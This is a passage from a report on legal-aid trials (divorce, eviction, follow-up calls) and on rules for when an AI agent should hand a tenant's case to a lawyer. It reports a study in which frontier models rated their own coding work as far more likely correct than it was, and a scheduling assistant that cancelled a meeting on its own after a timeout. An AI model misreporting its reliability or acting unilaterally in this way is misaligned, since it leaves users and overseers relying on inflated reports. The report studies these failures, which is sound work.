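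6. Notify the spouse again, usually wait 20 more days, and file a "Praecipe to Transmit Record", which tells the judge that the case is ready.
7. Supply the divorce decree for the judge to sign, on a form with the court's red seal, with the names typed on a typewriter and no mistakes.

The court disputes the last step, telling the researchers that it accepted black-and-white forms and routinely corrected errors itself. But the manual its staff recommended contradicted this, so a person following the instructions would still have gone looking for a typewriter. Philadelphia VIP had a version of the form for colour printers. The researchers had studied the process for weeks before a lawyer told them about it, as Roseanna Sommers, a psychologist on the team, recalls in Proof Over Precedent's *Legal Labyrinths Reveal Divorce Filing Woes* (2025). Greiner has also had law students go through the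 process as an exercise, and they had a lot of trouble, according to Harvard Law School's *Breaking up is hard to do*.

If someone missed a step, the court left the case open and sent no reminder. Sommers describes each waiting period as a chance to drop out, because people forget or their circumstances change. But most people had dropped out before filing anything. About 80% of those who filed got divorced, and the share was similar in both groups. The researchers did not ask people why they never filed. They suspect that the process looked overwhelming to people who already had too much to deal with, and that a failed marriage is painful to think about.

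Some people were also confused about whether a divorce case had been filed. A separate group of 60 applicants said their spouses had already sued for divorce, but the court had files for only 28. Some may have lied to get a lawyer sooner. An agent with access to court records could check for a filing before advising anyone.

The Philadelphia divorce trial is more encouraging for people building agents than the San Mateo study, where well-drafted answers barely changed how contested evictions ended. The Philadelphia lawyers succeeded mainly through paperwork and persistence, which software can provide cheaply. But nobody has tested whether an agent would do as well. A spouse may take a lawyer's letter more seriously than an agent's, and the court gave lawyers an easier route to the fee waiver. Even among the people offered a lawyer, half were not divorced after three years.

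### Follow-up calls in Atlanta

A cheaper remedy is for the helper to call back. In the hotline study, 60% of callers who remembered a follow-up call had a good result, compared with 42% of those who didn't remember one. Callers who phoned the hotline again did no better than those who called once. The hotlines didn't choose whom to call back at random, so the follow-up calls may not explain the higher rate of good results.

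The Legal Services Corporation's *Collecting Outcome Data on Limited Services* describes a service that Atlanta Legal Aid has built around follow-up calls. Its staff had found that many older callers were not acting on the advice they got, often for trivial reasons. Someone who qualified for food stamps might lose the application form or have no postage to mail it. Sending a stamped, addressed envelope and phoning within two weeks made a significant difference.

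In 2015 the office turned this into a routine. When a lawyer closes a case after giving advice or brief help, the lawyer can tick a box for follow-up and set a date for the first call. The date depends on the task. If the client has just applied for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, a volunteer calls after 45 days, when the decision should have arrived. The volunteer, usually a lawyer and often a retired one, reads the notes, repeats the advice, answers questions, sends any missing form and sets a date for the next call. If the client needs more help, the volunteer can send the case back to the staff.

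The office says its success rate in such cases rose from 50% before the service to 90% with it, but the two sets of cases differed. Staff choose mainly straightforward matters for follow-up and tend to leave out clients who are hard to work with. They also leave out clients who don't speak English, because none of the volunteers speak another language. But they look for clients who seem unlikely to manage alone, which should make the service's task harder.

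Volunteers also completed follow-up in only 580 of the 877 cases that staff assigned for it in 2016, because they could not reach the other clients or the clients declined. If the 90% counts only the completed cases, and the others succeeded half the time as before, the rate for all 877 would be about 76%. That would still be a large improvement, and the follow-up takes only a few phone calls.

The staff also learned from the calls where they had been giving too little help. They had assumed that people could apply for guardianship of an adult relative without a lawyer, because the probate court had a reputation for being easy to use. But volunteers kept hearing from clients who were stuck, and whose cases would otherwise have stayed in the records as closed. The office now gives some of these clients more extensive help.

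### What an agent could take over

Atlanta's volunteers reach few of the people who might need them. The office closes about 20,000 cases a year, roughly four-fifths of them after limited help, and the 580 follow-ups completed in 2016 covered less than 4% of those limited-help cases. An agent could follow up on every case, in the client's language and outside working hours. Where the court allows it, an agent could also file the papers itself, leaving one less task to follow up on.

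The main change is to where a stage ends. If an agent's job is to get an answer filed, explaining how to file is only part of the stage, which should end when the court confirms the filing. For every step left to the user, the agent needs a date and a way to check that it was done. The court's record is the best check, since the hotline callers' memories were so unreliable. If the date is close and nothing has happened, the agent should find out what is in the way and deal with it, for example by resending a form or explaining the step again more simply. The user should also know from the start who will do what. Some hotline callers lost because they thought the hotline was going to call, and some Atlanta clients were puzzled by calls nobody had told them to expect.

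Some steps need a person to be physically present. An agent can arrange for someone to deliver papers, but it can't sit in a courtroom for a tenant who has no car. *Longer trips to court cause evictions* (2023) found that distance alone can change the result of a case, and suggests that courts should use video more. Until they do, the agent may help more by arranging a lift or childcare than by improving the paperwork.

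An agent can put a form on the user's phone, ready to sign, but the user must swear that it is true. The easier it is to sign, the less likely people are to read the form, and a tenant could admit to a damaging fact with one tap. Philadelphia's consent divorces also needed the spouse's signature, which reminders to the client can't produce.

Fear is the hardest obstacle to deal with. In the hotline study, 44% of callers said that stress, depression, fear of a current or former partner, or something similar made their legal problem harder to handle, and these callers had worse results than the others. An agent can take over some of the work that overwhelms people, and encouragement may help some of them. But someone who is afraid of a violent husband may be right not to serve him with divorce papers yet, and an agent that keeps reminding her could put her in danger. The agent should ask why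 she has stopped before it sends another reminder. If she is afraid, a human adviser should talk to her about what to do next.

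## Help with negotiation and hearings

The Philadelphia divorce lawyers faced almost no opposition, but in an eviction, the landlord wants the home or the rent and usually has a lawyer. Caspi and Rafkin's *Legal Assistance for Evictions* (2024) reports that in Shelby County, Tennessee, which includes Memphis, 91% of landlords and 5% of tenants have a lawyer in eviction cases. After the tenant's answer is filed, someone has to bargain with the landlord's lawyer and perhaps speak to a judge. Human experts seem most useful at these stages, because a tenant who accepts bad terms in a courthouse hallway can rarely undo them.

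In San Mateo, tenants whose lawyers also negotiated for them did no better than those who only got a drafted answer, but that help was not assigned at random. Four randomised trials give firmer evidence. Lawyers made a large difference in New York and in one Massachusetts court, but no detectable difference in another Massachusetts court. In Memphis, they made a large difference until a rent-relief programme closed.

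### New York and Massachusetts

Seron, Frankel and colleagues (2001), in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*, reported the first trial, held in Manhattan in 1993 and 1994. A small Legal Aid Society team at the courthouse guided volunteers from law firms, who represented one group of tenants. Court clerks sent both groups' cases to the same judges, so a lenient judge could not favour one group. Final judgments were entered against 22% of the tenants with lawyers and 51% of those without. Tenants with lawyers also faced far fewer eviction orders and more often got agreements that required the landlord to make repairs or reduce the rent. Their cases took longer to reach judgment but involved fewer motions.

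Those figures are for the effect of having a lawyer. If that effect is truly 29 points, the effect of being offered a lawyer was only about 15 points, because many tenants who received the offer never had a lawyer.

The first Massachusetts trial comes closer to the choice facing the developer of a drafting agent, because the tenants had already had help with their forms when the researchers randomly chose which of them would be offered full representation. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) studied 129 eviction cases in a District Court, which hears many kinds of case. Almost all the tenants had help filling in their answers and their requests for the landlord's evidence, and most attended a class on how eviction cases work. A legal aid office then offered full representation to 76 of them, and nearly all of the other 53 went on alone.

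About 66% of the tenants with an offer kept their homes, compared with 38% of the others. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts the gain at 11 to 45 percentage points. Tenants with an offer also gained an average of 9.4 months' rent, counting landlord payments and rent they no longer had to pay, compared with 1.9 months for the others. Results among tenants with an offer varied so widely that a few very large wins probably account for much of their average.

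The same researchers ran the second trial with another legal aid office, whose cases went mostly to a specialised Housing Court (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012, *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*). They followed 184 people, just over half of whom had received a notice from the landlord but had not yet been sued. Each person first attended a class or met one of the office's lawyers. The office then offered full representation to 85 people and referred the other 99 to its lawyer-for-the-day programme.

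Lawyer-for-the-day programmes station lawyers at the courthouse to help people who have a hearing that day. In Massachusetts, they began in the late 1980s and early 1990s with simple advice, and the lawyers gradually took on mediation and then arguments before the judge. In this trial, the lawyer spent 10 to 25 minutes in the hallway learning the facts, then negotiated with the landlord and went with the tenant to a mediation session, which usually took 20 to 30 minutes. The lawyer did not file motions or speak to the judge for these tenants, and stopped representing them at the end of the day.

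Lawyers spent an average of 12.4 hours on each case in the group offered full representation and about 1.7 hours on each case in the other group. Greiner and colleagues think 1.7 is an overestimate, because they counted two hours for every time the court called a case. Yet 33% of the people offered full representation kept their homes, compared with 34% of the others. In disputes about money, the group offered full representation saved an average of 1.8 months' rent, and the other group saved 1.6 months' rent.

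| Trial | Help for the comparison group | Result | Lawyer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | No lawyer from the project | Final judgment against the tenant | 22% | 51% |
| Massachusetts District Court | Help with forms, usually a class | Kept the home | 66% | 38% |
| Massachusetts Housing Court | Class or meeting, then lawyer for the day | Kept the home | 33% | 34% |
| Memphis | An email about tenants' rights | Eviction judgment within 180 days | about 39% | 61% |

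*The Massachusetts rows show the effect of an offer of full representation. The other two show the effect of having a lawyer.*

The results in the table cover different kinds of events. A tenant can have a judgment against them and still reach a deal to stay, or can move out under pressure before any judgment. The Massachusetts study recorded who had the home at the end, which matters more to the tenant than whether there was a judgment.

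The Housing Court trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from full representation. In the researchers' statistical models, the effect on keeping the home could be as large as nine percentage points in one direction or seven in the other. A simpler calculation based on group sizes gives a wider range, from 15 points worse to 13 points better. There were also hints of a benefit in two other outcomes. About 50% of people who had an offer of full representation before any lawsuit ended up in court, compared with 60% of those without an offer. Among those who had to leave after being sued, people with an offer had an average of 113 days to move, compared with 82 for the others. Both differences could be due to chance, and the extra time went mostly to people who would have had a long time anyway.

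Only 56% of comparison group members whose cases reached court used the lawyer for the day. The others had called the office, attended a meeting and heard about the programme, and the desk was easy to see on the way to the courtroom. Greiner and colleagues suspect that many did not realise they could still use the programme. Full representation thus did no better than a mixture of very brief help and no further help, which makes the result harder to explain.

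### Why the two Massachusetts trials disagree

The two effects differ by about 29 points, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce between trials of this size. State law was the same in both courts, and the tenants were roughly similar in rent, physical disability and how many faced eviction over unpaid rent.

The lawyer for the day may simply have been very good. Most of these cases ended in a deal, so a lawyer who was there for the bargaining may have done everything useful that a lawyer could do. If so, an office could help seven people in the hours it now spends on one. But if brief help in the Housing Court was as good as full representation, its tenants should have done much better than the District Court tenants who got help only with forms. Instead, about a third of each group kept their homes, and each group saved less than two months' rent on average. Greiner and colleagues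 were therefore not fully convinced by this explanation, although they warn that comparing results across two courts is risky.

The two offices' clients may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The District Court office wrote to tenants soon after landlords sued them, then chose cases where it thought a lawyer could turn a loss into a win. The Housing Court office waited for people to call. A task force of the Boston Bar Association, which had set up both trials, wanted to reserve full representation for people with a related disability, people accused of a crime, and people at risk of serious injustice. The Housing Court lawyers did not apply those limits strictly. Their clients may therefore have included many people with hopeless cases, along with organised and persistent people who could manage without a lawyer.

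Greiner and colleagues doubt that this explains everything. They argue that even if a lawyer could help only some of the Housing Court clients, the group with an offer should have done at least slightly better, and the results were almost identical. The trial's small size weakens this objection. If a third of the Housing Court clients were the kind of people the District Court office would have chosen, a gain of 28 points for them would average about nine points across the whole group. A trial of 184 people could easily miss a difference of that size.

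The lawyers also worked differently. In the District Court, tenants offered full representation demanded a jury in 81% of cases and filed an average of 1.4 motions before judgment, compared with 18% and 0.18 in the Housing Court. The Housing Court lawyers told the researchers that they tried to settle without making things difficult for the landlord's lawyer or the court. This approach was reasonable because the same judge heard nearly all their cases and jury trials were hard to schedule.

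District Court tenants without an offer demanded a jury almost as often, in 74% of cases, but most of them lost their homes. Greiner and colleagues suggest that landlords take the threat of a trial more seriously when a lawyer makes it. This fits San Mateo, where tenants' many requests for a jury led to no jury trials. If this explanation is right, an agent that ticks the jury box on a form gives the tenant little to bargain with unless a lawyer is ready to take the case to trial.

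The Housing Court may also have left lawyers little room to change anything. Almost no case reached the judge until the two sides had been through mediation with a Housing Specialist, a court employee with far more power than an ordinary mediator. The specialists investigated the facts, proposed terms and predicted how the judge would rule. If mediation failed, the judge pressed the parties to settle. Only seven of the 137 cases that went to court had any hearing with evidence. Greiner and colleagues describe an older study of juvenile courts that shows how much a court's practices can matter. In one court, offering children a lawyer cut findings of delinquency from 56% to 40%. In another, where informal procedures let judges discourage lawyers from asserting their clients' rights, the offer had no visible effect.

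Two trials are not enough to separate these explanations. J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States* points out that the researchers could not distinguish the effect of more help from the effect of the lawyers' style, which may have been a response to the court. The choice of clients seems the most likely main cause, because the District Court office looked for cases where a lawyer could change the outcome. But a lawyer in a court that pushes everyone into mediation would probably achieve less even with well-chosen clients.

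It helps an agent's developer to know how the local court usually resolves cases before choosing what kind of lawyer to hand off to. A lawyer for the day may be as useful as a lawyer for the whole case where nearly every case ends in a forceful mediation session. But if a lawyer can credibly threaten a trial, many tenants who are handed to a lawyer for only the day could lose their homes as a result.

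### Memphis before and after rental assistance

Memphis was a hard place to test whether lawyers help tenants, because Tennessee landlords can evict over any amount of unpaid rent and tenants have few defences. For instance, a tenant cannot rely on the landlord's failure to make repairs unless the tenant gave notice of the problem before withholding rent. Tenants have stronger defences in New York, Massachusetts and California.

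Starting in March 2022, a Memphis non-profit called The Works used a lottery to offer lawyers to tenants whose landlords had already sued them. Caspi and Rafkin compared 307 tenants who received an offer with 833 who received only an email with basic information about their rights. Two full-time lawyers at The Works took most of the cases. Another 14 lawyers, who had brief training in evictions, came from outside firms where they handled matters such as wills and injury claims. Each case cost between $250 and $350.

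Within 180 days, 61% of the tenants who weren't offered a lawyer had an eviction judgment against them. Having a lawyer reduced that by 22.5 percentage points, with a likely range of about 13 to 32 points. Being offered one had a smaller effect, 13.9 points, because some tenants never accepted the offer or turned out to be ineligible. Lawyers also reduced the average amount that courts ordered tenants to pay by $1,196, from $2,311.

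During the first ten months, tenants could also get help from a $100 million federal emergency fund created during the pandemic. It paid overdue rent and usually one or two months of future rent, about $4,000 on average. The fund stopped taking new applications around the start of September 2022 and closed on 31 December, roughly halfway through the trial. Caspi and Rafkin registered a plan to compare the two periods ten days before the fund closed, so they did not choose this comparison after seeing the results.

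| Effect of having a lawyer on eviction judgments | Reduction | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trial, after 180 days | 22.5 points | 13 to 32 |
| While the fund was open, after 180 days | 37 points | 23 to 51 |
| After it closed, at 30 days | 18.6 points | 4 to 33 |
| After it closed, at 180 days | 8.0 points | −6 to 22 |

*Ranges calculated from the standard errors. A negative number means more judgments.*

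After the fund closed, lawyers could still delay evictions but could no longer reliably stop them. They requested continuances (postponements of the hearing) at about the same rate as before, and tenants gained roughly 21 days before a judgment. A benefit of up to 20 points at 180 days is still possible, because splitting the trial into two periods left fewer tenants in each. But the drop in benefit between the two periods was too large to explain by chance.

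The study was still a working paper in May 2026, when its two authors gave newer figures in an interview for Proof Over Precedent's *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026). While the fund was open, 63% of tenants who were not offered a lawyer had a judgment within 180 days, compared with about 20% of those who had one. After it closed, there was no detectable difference between the groups at 180 days. The contrast is slightly stronger in these figures than in the 2024 version.

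### Whether the money made the difference

Lawyers helped tenants apply to the fund and could speed up payment through the court. They could also offer to get the landlord the money sooner if the landlord dropped the case. Tenants with a lawyer were 23.8 percentage points more likely to receive a payment.

But the lottery decided only who was offered a lawyer. The fund closed for everyone at once, so something else that changed at the start of 2023 might explain why lawyers' effect dropped. To check, Caspi and Rafkin went back to the months when the fund was open and adjusted for which tenants had received a payment. If lawyers worked mainly by getting tenants money, their effect should shrink after the adjustment. The effect of the offer fell from 21 points to 14 with a simple adjustment and to about 9 with the most detailed one. By that measure, rental assistance explains between 41% and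 72% of the drop from 21 points to 4 after the fund closed.

Tenants who got the money may have differed from those who did not, perhaps by being on better terms with their landlords. The researchers therefore also made a comparison based on the fund's backlogs. In some weeks so many people applied that every applicant had a lower chance of a payment, whatever the tenant or landlord was like. This comparison gave a similar answer, and the researchers found no other change in Memphis at the time that could explain the drop. The evidence on the fund is good, though not as strong as the evidence on lawyers across the whole trial.

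Rent money alone may not be enough either. *Lawyers Aren't Rent* (Brodie and Bowman, 2023) argues that most tenants facing eviction need money more than a lawyer, since three-quarters of eviction cases are about unpaid rent. The Memphis results partly support this. But Caspi and Rafkin cite two other studies, one of them co-written by Rafkin, in which emergency rental assistance without a lawyer had only small effects on evictions. A landlord who receives a cheque can still continue the case unless somebody gets a promise to drop it.

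The Works also tried a cheaper kind of help, closer to what an agent would provide. It offered about 200 tenants a session with a counsellor, either a social worker or a law student, who coached them but did not go to court or contact the landlord. The researchers said in the interview that this was not enough to match what the lawyers did. This is weak evidence against coaching, because many of the tenants did not hear from a counsellor until long after their case was over. The researchers suggest that lawyers helped by getting the hearing postponed until the money arrived and by convincing the landlord that it was coming.

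Rental assistance may also help explain why trials in different places disagree. The volunteer lawyers in New York could also negotiate for emergency rent payments, decades before the pandemic. When Caspi and Rafkin combined the existing studies, their best estimate was that the availability of such money explained a little over half of the variation in results. But there are only a handful of studies, and they differ in many other ways. It is also less obvious how rental assistance would explain the gap between two Massachusetts courts at about the same time. Another trial could help, and researchers have completed one in two Tulsa ZIP codes, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Legal Aid in the Eviction Context* (2025).

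Results from Kansas City, which began giving tenants free lawyers in June 2022, are encouraging but harder to interpret. *Investigating the Impact of Kansas City’s Tenant Right to Counsel Program* (2026) compared cases there with cases in neighbouring towns, before and after the programme began. Default and eviction judgments both became less likely in the city. Judgments against tenants also fell in two of the neighbouring towns, but by less, according to WashU Public Health's *Right-to-counsel program reduces likelihood of eviction*. Lawyers told the researchers that judges in those towns had probably learned more about tenants' rights through the Kansas City programme. If so, the comparison understates the programme's effect. Rent relief probably played a part as well.

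### What the lawyer can obtain

These trials suggest that contested stages are a good place for a handoff only when the lawyer has some means of improving the outcome. In Memphis this was the emergency fund. In the District Court it was probably a believable threat of a trial, in cases with a real defence. An agent that sends every tenant to a lawyer before the settlement conference may achieve very little for those who owe the rent, have no defence and cannot get help paying. A lawyer can perhaps win these tenants three weeks, using an hour that might have helped another tenant keep a home.

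The developer can find out much of this before launch. The main things to know about each court are which defences its judges accept, whether any fund is paying overdue rent, and whether the available lawyers will stay until trial. These facts also change. A developer who tested a handoff in Memphis in the autumn of 2022 would have seen excellent results, but by the following spring it would have helped tenants far less, even though the lawyers were just as good and tenants were just as likely to reach them.

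The agent can also do more before it hands over the case. The Memphis fund asked for a copy of the lease and a record of the unpaid rent, and tenants often needed the landlord's cooperation to get them. An agent could collect these and submit the application on the day the landlord sues, so that the lawyer starts the negotiation with the money nearly secured. The authors suggested in the interview that tenants might also file for a continuance themselves with limited help, which an agent could provide by drafting the request. Somebody would still need to persuade the landlord to wait and put the deal in writing, and nobody has tested whether a landlord would believe an agent.

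Specialist lawyers may matter less for this than expected. In Memphis, the full-time eviction lawyers won more continuances than the outside lawyers did. They also seemed to avoid more judgments, but that difference could be due to chance. The Works assigned cases to whichever lawyer was free, not at random, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the pattern holds up, a service could refer tenants to a wider pool of lawyers, as long as someone explains to those lawyers how to use the local fund.

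Tenants valued lawyers for more than their results in court. After the fund closed, Caspi and Rafkin asked 227 applicants to choose between a lawyer and various sums of cash, and carried out some of the choices so that people would answer seriously. On average, tenants wanted $691 to give up the lawyer, about twice what a lawyer cost. Their average income was about $1,400 a month, yet 42% preferred a lawyer to $1,000. Overconfidence does not seem to explain this, since tenants who correctly expected that a lawyer would not prevent a judgment still valued one at more than $600.

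When the researchers asked why, 63% said a lawyer would reduce stress and 56% mentioned negotiating out of court. Only 39% said a lawyer could fight the eviction in court. A handoff may therefore be worth its cost to a frightened tenant even if it wins nothing from the landlord. An agent might provide some of the same comfort by explaining each step and answering questions at night, but these tenants were choosing a human lawyer, and the researchers didn't ask what they would pay for software.

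## The decision rule for handing over

A developer who knows what the local lawyers can obtain still needs a rule for deciding, in each case, whether the agent should carry on or hand the tenant to a lawyer. Researchers in pattern recognition and machine learning have worked on a simpler form of this question for decades. Most of their rules assume that the expert always receives the case, which is far from true of legal referrals. Only 18% of the hotline callers advised to hire a private lawyer did so.

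### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify something. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and c for declining. The expected penalty for answering is then the chance of error, so the system should decline whenever that chance is greater than c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the system should answer only if its probability of being right is above 80%. The estimate doesn't have to be precise enough to distinguish 88% from 96%, because the system would answer in both cases.

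With real costs, c is the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. If a lawyer's review costs $50 and a mistake costs the tenant $500, an agent should decline when its chance of error is above 10%. The cost of review is much easier to estimate than the cost of a lost home. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies a similar rule to content moderation, calculates the cost of review by multiplying the reviewers' time by their hourly pay.

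Language models don't follow Chow's rule unprompted. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations. Each model received a hint about how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and chose between acting on its prediction and escalating to a human. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same company, did so at 91%. Neither size nor design explained the differences. A developer who lets the model decide when to escalate is therefore relying on a threshold that no one chose and that varies from model to model.

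### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every case the model declines, whoever takes over. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed learning to defer, which also accounts for the expert's strengths and weaknesses. In their example, a model that detects skin cancer is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, it would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

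Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put this as a formula. If all errors are equally costly and the expert's time is free, the system should pass on a case when

chance that the expert is right on this case ≥ chance that the model is right on this case.

The expert may have information that the model lacks, such as how a particular judge treats late rent. Mozannar and Sontag also show that a model with limited capacity shouldn't be trained to be equally good at everything. If the expert already handles one group of cases perfectly, the model is more useful if it specialises in the rest. By the same logic, the developer of a legal agent should put the most work into cases that lawyers handle badly or never reach.

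These rules are applied once per case, but an agent may find out halfway through that it is struggling. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives a threshold for handing over mid-task. If little work remains, the agent should hand over when its chance of success is below the expert's chance minus the cost of the handover, measured as a share of the cost of an error. For example, if the expert is right 90% of the time and a handover costs a tenth as much as an error, the threshold is 80%. If a lot of costly work remains, the agent should hand over sooner. Shaikh's expert is a stronger AI model that always accepts the handover.

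### Adding the completion rate

A lawyer may not pick up the case at all. Four numbers are enough to allow for this:

- a is the chance of a good outcome if the agent continues
- h is the chance if the expert takes over
- f is the chance if the transfer fails
- q is the completion rate, the share of attempted handoffs after which the expert takes up the case.

If the agent attempts a handoff, the expert takes over with probability q and the transfer fails with probability 1 − q. Ignoring costs, the agent should hand off when

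qh + (1 − q)f > a.

If h > f, this is the same as requiring q > (a − f) / (h − f).

For example, let h = 0.66 and f = 0.33, close to the best and worst shares of tenants who kept their homes in the Massachusetts trials. Let a = 0.45, an invented figure because nobody has measured it. The break-even completion rate is then 0.12 / 0.33, or about 0.36. The middle column below shows the results if the agent stops work when it attempts the handoff.

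| Completion rate | Homes kept per 100 tenants if the agent stops | If the agent keeps working until a lawyer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| No handoff attempted | 45 | 45 |
| 18% | 39 | 49 |
| 36% | 45 | 53 |
| 50% | 50 | 56 |

*Illustrative figures, rounded.*

The lawyer is much better than the agent in this example, so learning to defer would send every tenant to the lawyer. At a completion rate of 18%, six more tenants in every 100 would lose their homes as a result.

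The formula also shows which improvement would save the most homes. At that completion rate, improving the outcome of failed transfers by ten points would save eight more homes per 100 tenants, because most of the transfers fail. Raising the completion rate by ten points would save about three, and raising the lawyer's success rate by ten points would save about two.

### Working until the expert accepts

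The easiest way to improve the outcome of failed transfers is to have the agent keep working until a lawyer accepts the case. A tenant whose transfer fails is then no worse off than if the agent had never tried, so f equals a. The rule becomes qh + (1 − q)a > a, which simplifies to h > a for any completion rate above zero. In the example, attempting a handoff is now the better choice even at an 18% completion rate. For instance, an agent could ask for a lawyer on the day the tenant receives the court papers, draft the answer in the meantime, and file it just before the deadline if no lawyer has accepted.

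Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe software assistants that their research group used to reschedule meetings and volunteer people for presentations. In an early version, an assistant that had passed a decision to its user waited indefinitely for a reply while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team then added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant made the decision without the user. One assistant reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.

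Scerri and colleagues fixed this by having the assistant plan a sequence of steps in advance. It could ask the user, briefly postpone the event to gain time, ask again, and decide alone only if waiting became too harmful. They scored each plan by the quality of the decision minus the harm from the delay, weighted by the chance of getting a reply at each moment. Planning ahead also prevented mistakes like that of an earlier assistant, which had postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. In an eviction, the agent could gain time by asking the court to postpone the hearing. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests similar strategies for today's agents, provided that they account for unavailable humans and irreversible actions.

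Continuing is unsafe when the agent is handing off because it shouldn't take the next step. If it hands off a request for admissions for a lawyer to check, it can't answer the request while it waits. Continuing can also make the lawyer less useful. If the agent agrees to a payment plan before a lawyer accepts the case, the lawyer has less to negotiate, so h is lower than when the agent requested the handoff. While it waits, the agent should stick to work that a lawyer can still change, such as collecting documents and preparing drafts. The exception is a filing that the tenant needs to avoid a default.

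The tenant may also relax after hearing that the agent has asked for a lawyer, like the hotline callers who waited for a callback. If this happens, f falls below a even though the agent is still working. The agent should tell the tenant plainly that no lawyer has accepted the case yet and explain what the tenant still has to do.

### Sharing a scarce expert

A lawyer who takes one tenant's case has less time for the next. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, account for the resulting queue. In their model, the system should hand over a question when the expected loss from an error is greater than the loss from the review plus the loss from delaying later questions. Suppose an error is a loss of 100 and a review is a loss of 10. With no queue, the system should hand over any question it is less than 90% sure of answering correctly. If the delay adds a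 loss of 30, the threshold drops to 60%.

An agent can sometimes save the expert's time by finding the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that each lack one piece of information and share one human. For example, a legal agent may need to know whether the landlord's lawyer has agreed to a postponement. The answer might be in the office's case notes, or only the supervising lawyer might know. The agent can search the notes, ask the lawyer, or get on with other parts of the task.

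Each failed search makes it less likely that the notes contain the answer. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, there is a 60% chance that the information is in the records, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success, but after four failures the next has only about a 4% chance. An agent with no other work left needs two thresholds, both counted in failed searches:

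- **Before asking:** the number of failures after which it should interrupt the human. This depends on the cost of an interruption. If each period of delay costs 1, the agent in the example should ask immediately when an interruption costs up to 1.5, after one failure when it costs 3, and after three failures when it costs 8.
- **After asking:** the number of failures after which it should stop searching and just wait for the reply. In the example this is five, whatever the interruption cost, because the agent has already interrupted the human.

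If interruptions barely disrupt the expert, the agent should ask early, keep searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask even sooner, because the reply can arrive while it works. A developer who judges agents by how rarely they ask would therefore discourage some useful questions.

The best order for answering questions depends on everything in the queue. Suppose an urgent question has a 75% chance of being answerable from the records, and a less urgent one has a 10% chance. With only these two waiting, the human should answer the urgent one first. If a third question arrives that only the human can answer, the human should start with the less urgent one instead. A search of the records will probably answer the urgent question, which leaves the human free for the third.

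In 864 simulated sets of tasks, Wang and colleagues' method for coordinating the agents cost 18% to 31% less on average than three simple rules, such as always asking. They also tested it with language-model agents choosing suppliers. When searching was expensive, its saving over a method that ignored how questions delay each other was 11% with a human who was rarely available and zero with one who was always available.

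In the model, the human's answers are always correct and the agent never acts on a guess. The model is therefore a good guide to asking for missing facts, but not to whether the agent can be trusted with a decision such as which response to file.

### Estimating the agent's chances and the expert's

The completion-rate rule is reliable only if the numbers used in it are accurate. In the worked example, an agent whose true chance of success is 40% should hand off if the completion rate is above 21%, but if its true chance is 50%, the completion rate has to be above 52%. No trial of legal help has measured success rates precisely enough to distinguish 40% from 50%.

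Asking the agent how likely it is to succeed works badly. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the best models at the start of 2026 on 100 difficult coding tasks. After each attempt, the same model reviewed the work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
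| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

If the agent in the worked example overrated itself by just 25 points, it would put its chance at 70%, above the lawyer's 66%, and would never hand off. Telling the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 points. A developer can also scale the estimates down to match past results, which worked very well on average for the GPT model. But scaling doesn't help the agent tell its failures from its successes, and the GPT model did that only slightly better than chance.

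Training can help with both problems. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training agents on whether their attempts succeeded gave a reliable early signal of the final result. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained a small model to work through the costs before deciding, and it then made the right choice almost every time. But when they removed the hint about accuracy, the model used an invented figure and was right only about 84% of the time. It had learned to apply the rule, but the developer still had to supply the agent's chance of success.

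Records of past cases are a better source than the agent's opinion, but they can mislead too. In Saketos and colleagues' system, only an expert's review reveals whether an answer was right. If the system overestimates its accuracy on one kind of question, it stops sending those questions to the expert, and the mistake goes undetected. To prevent this, they assume the lowest plausible accuracy until the expert has reviewed enough answers. Legal results are easier to see, because the court records who lost the home. But if the agent hands off only its hardest cases, the lawyers' success rate will be lower than it would be across all cases.

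The expert's chances also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy patients in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. The paper's own system tracks an expert's recent results and hands over fewer cases when those results get worse. It beat systems that ignored time, though only with simulated experts. Outside events, such as the closing of the Memphis rent-relief fund, can also lower h. The developer should then update h immediately instead of waiting months for new court results.

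### Fixed limits for rare, severe harm

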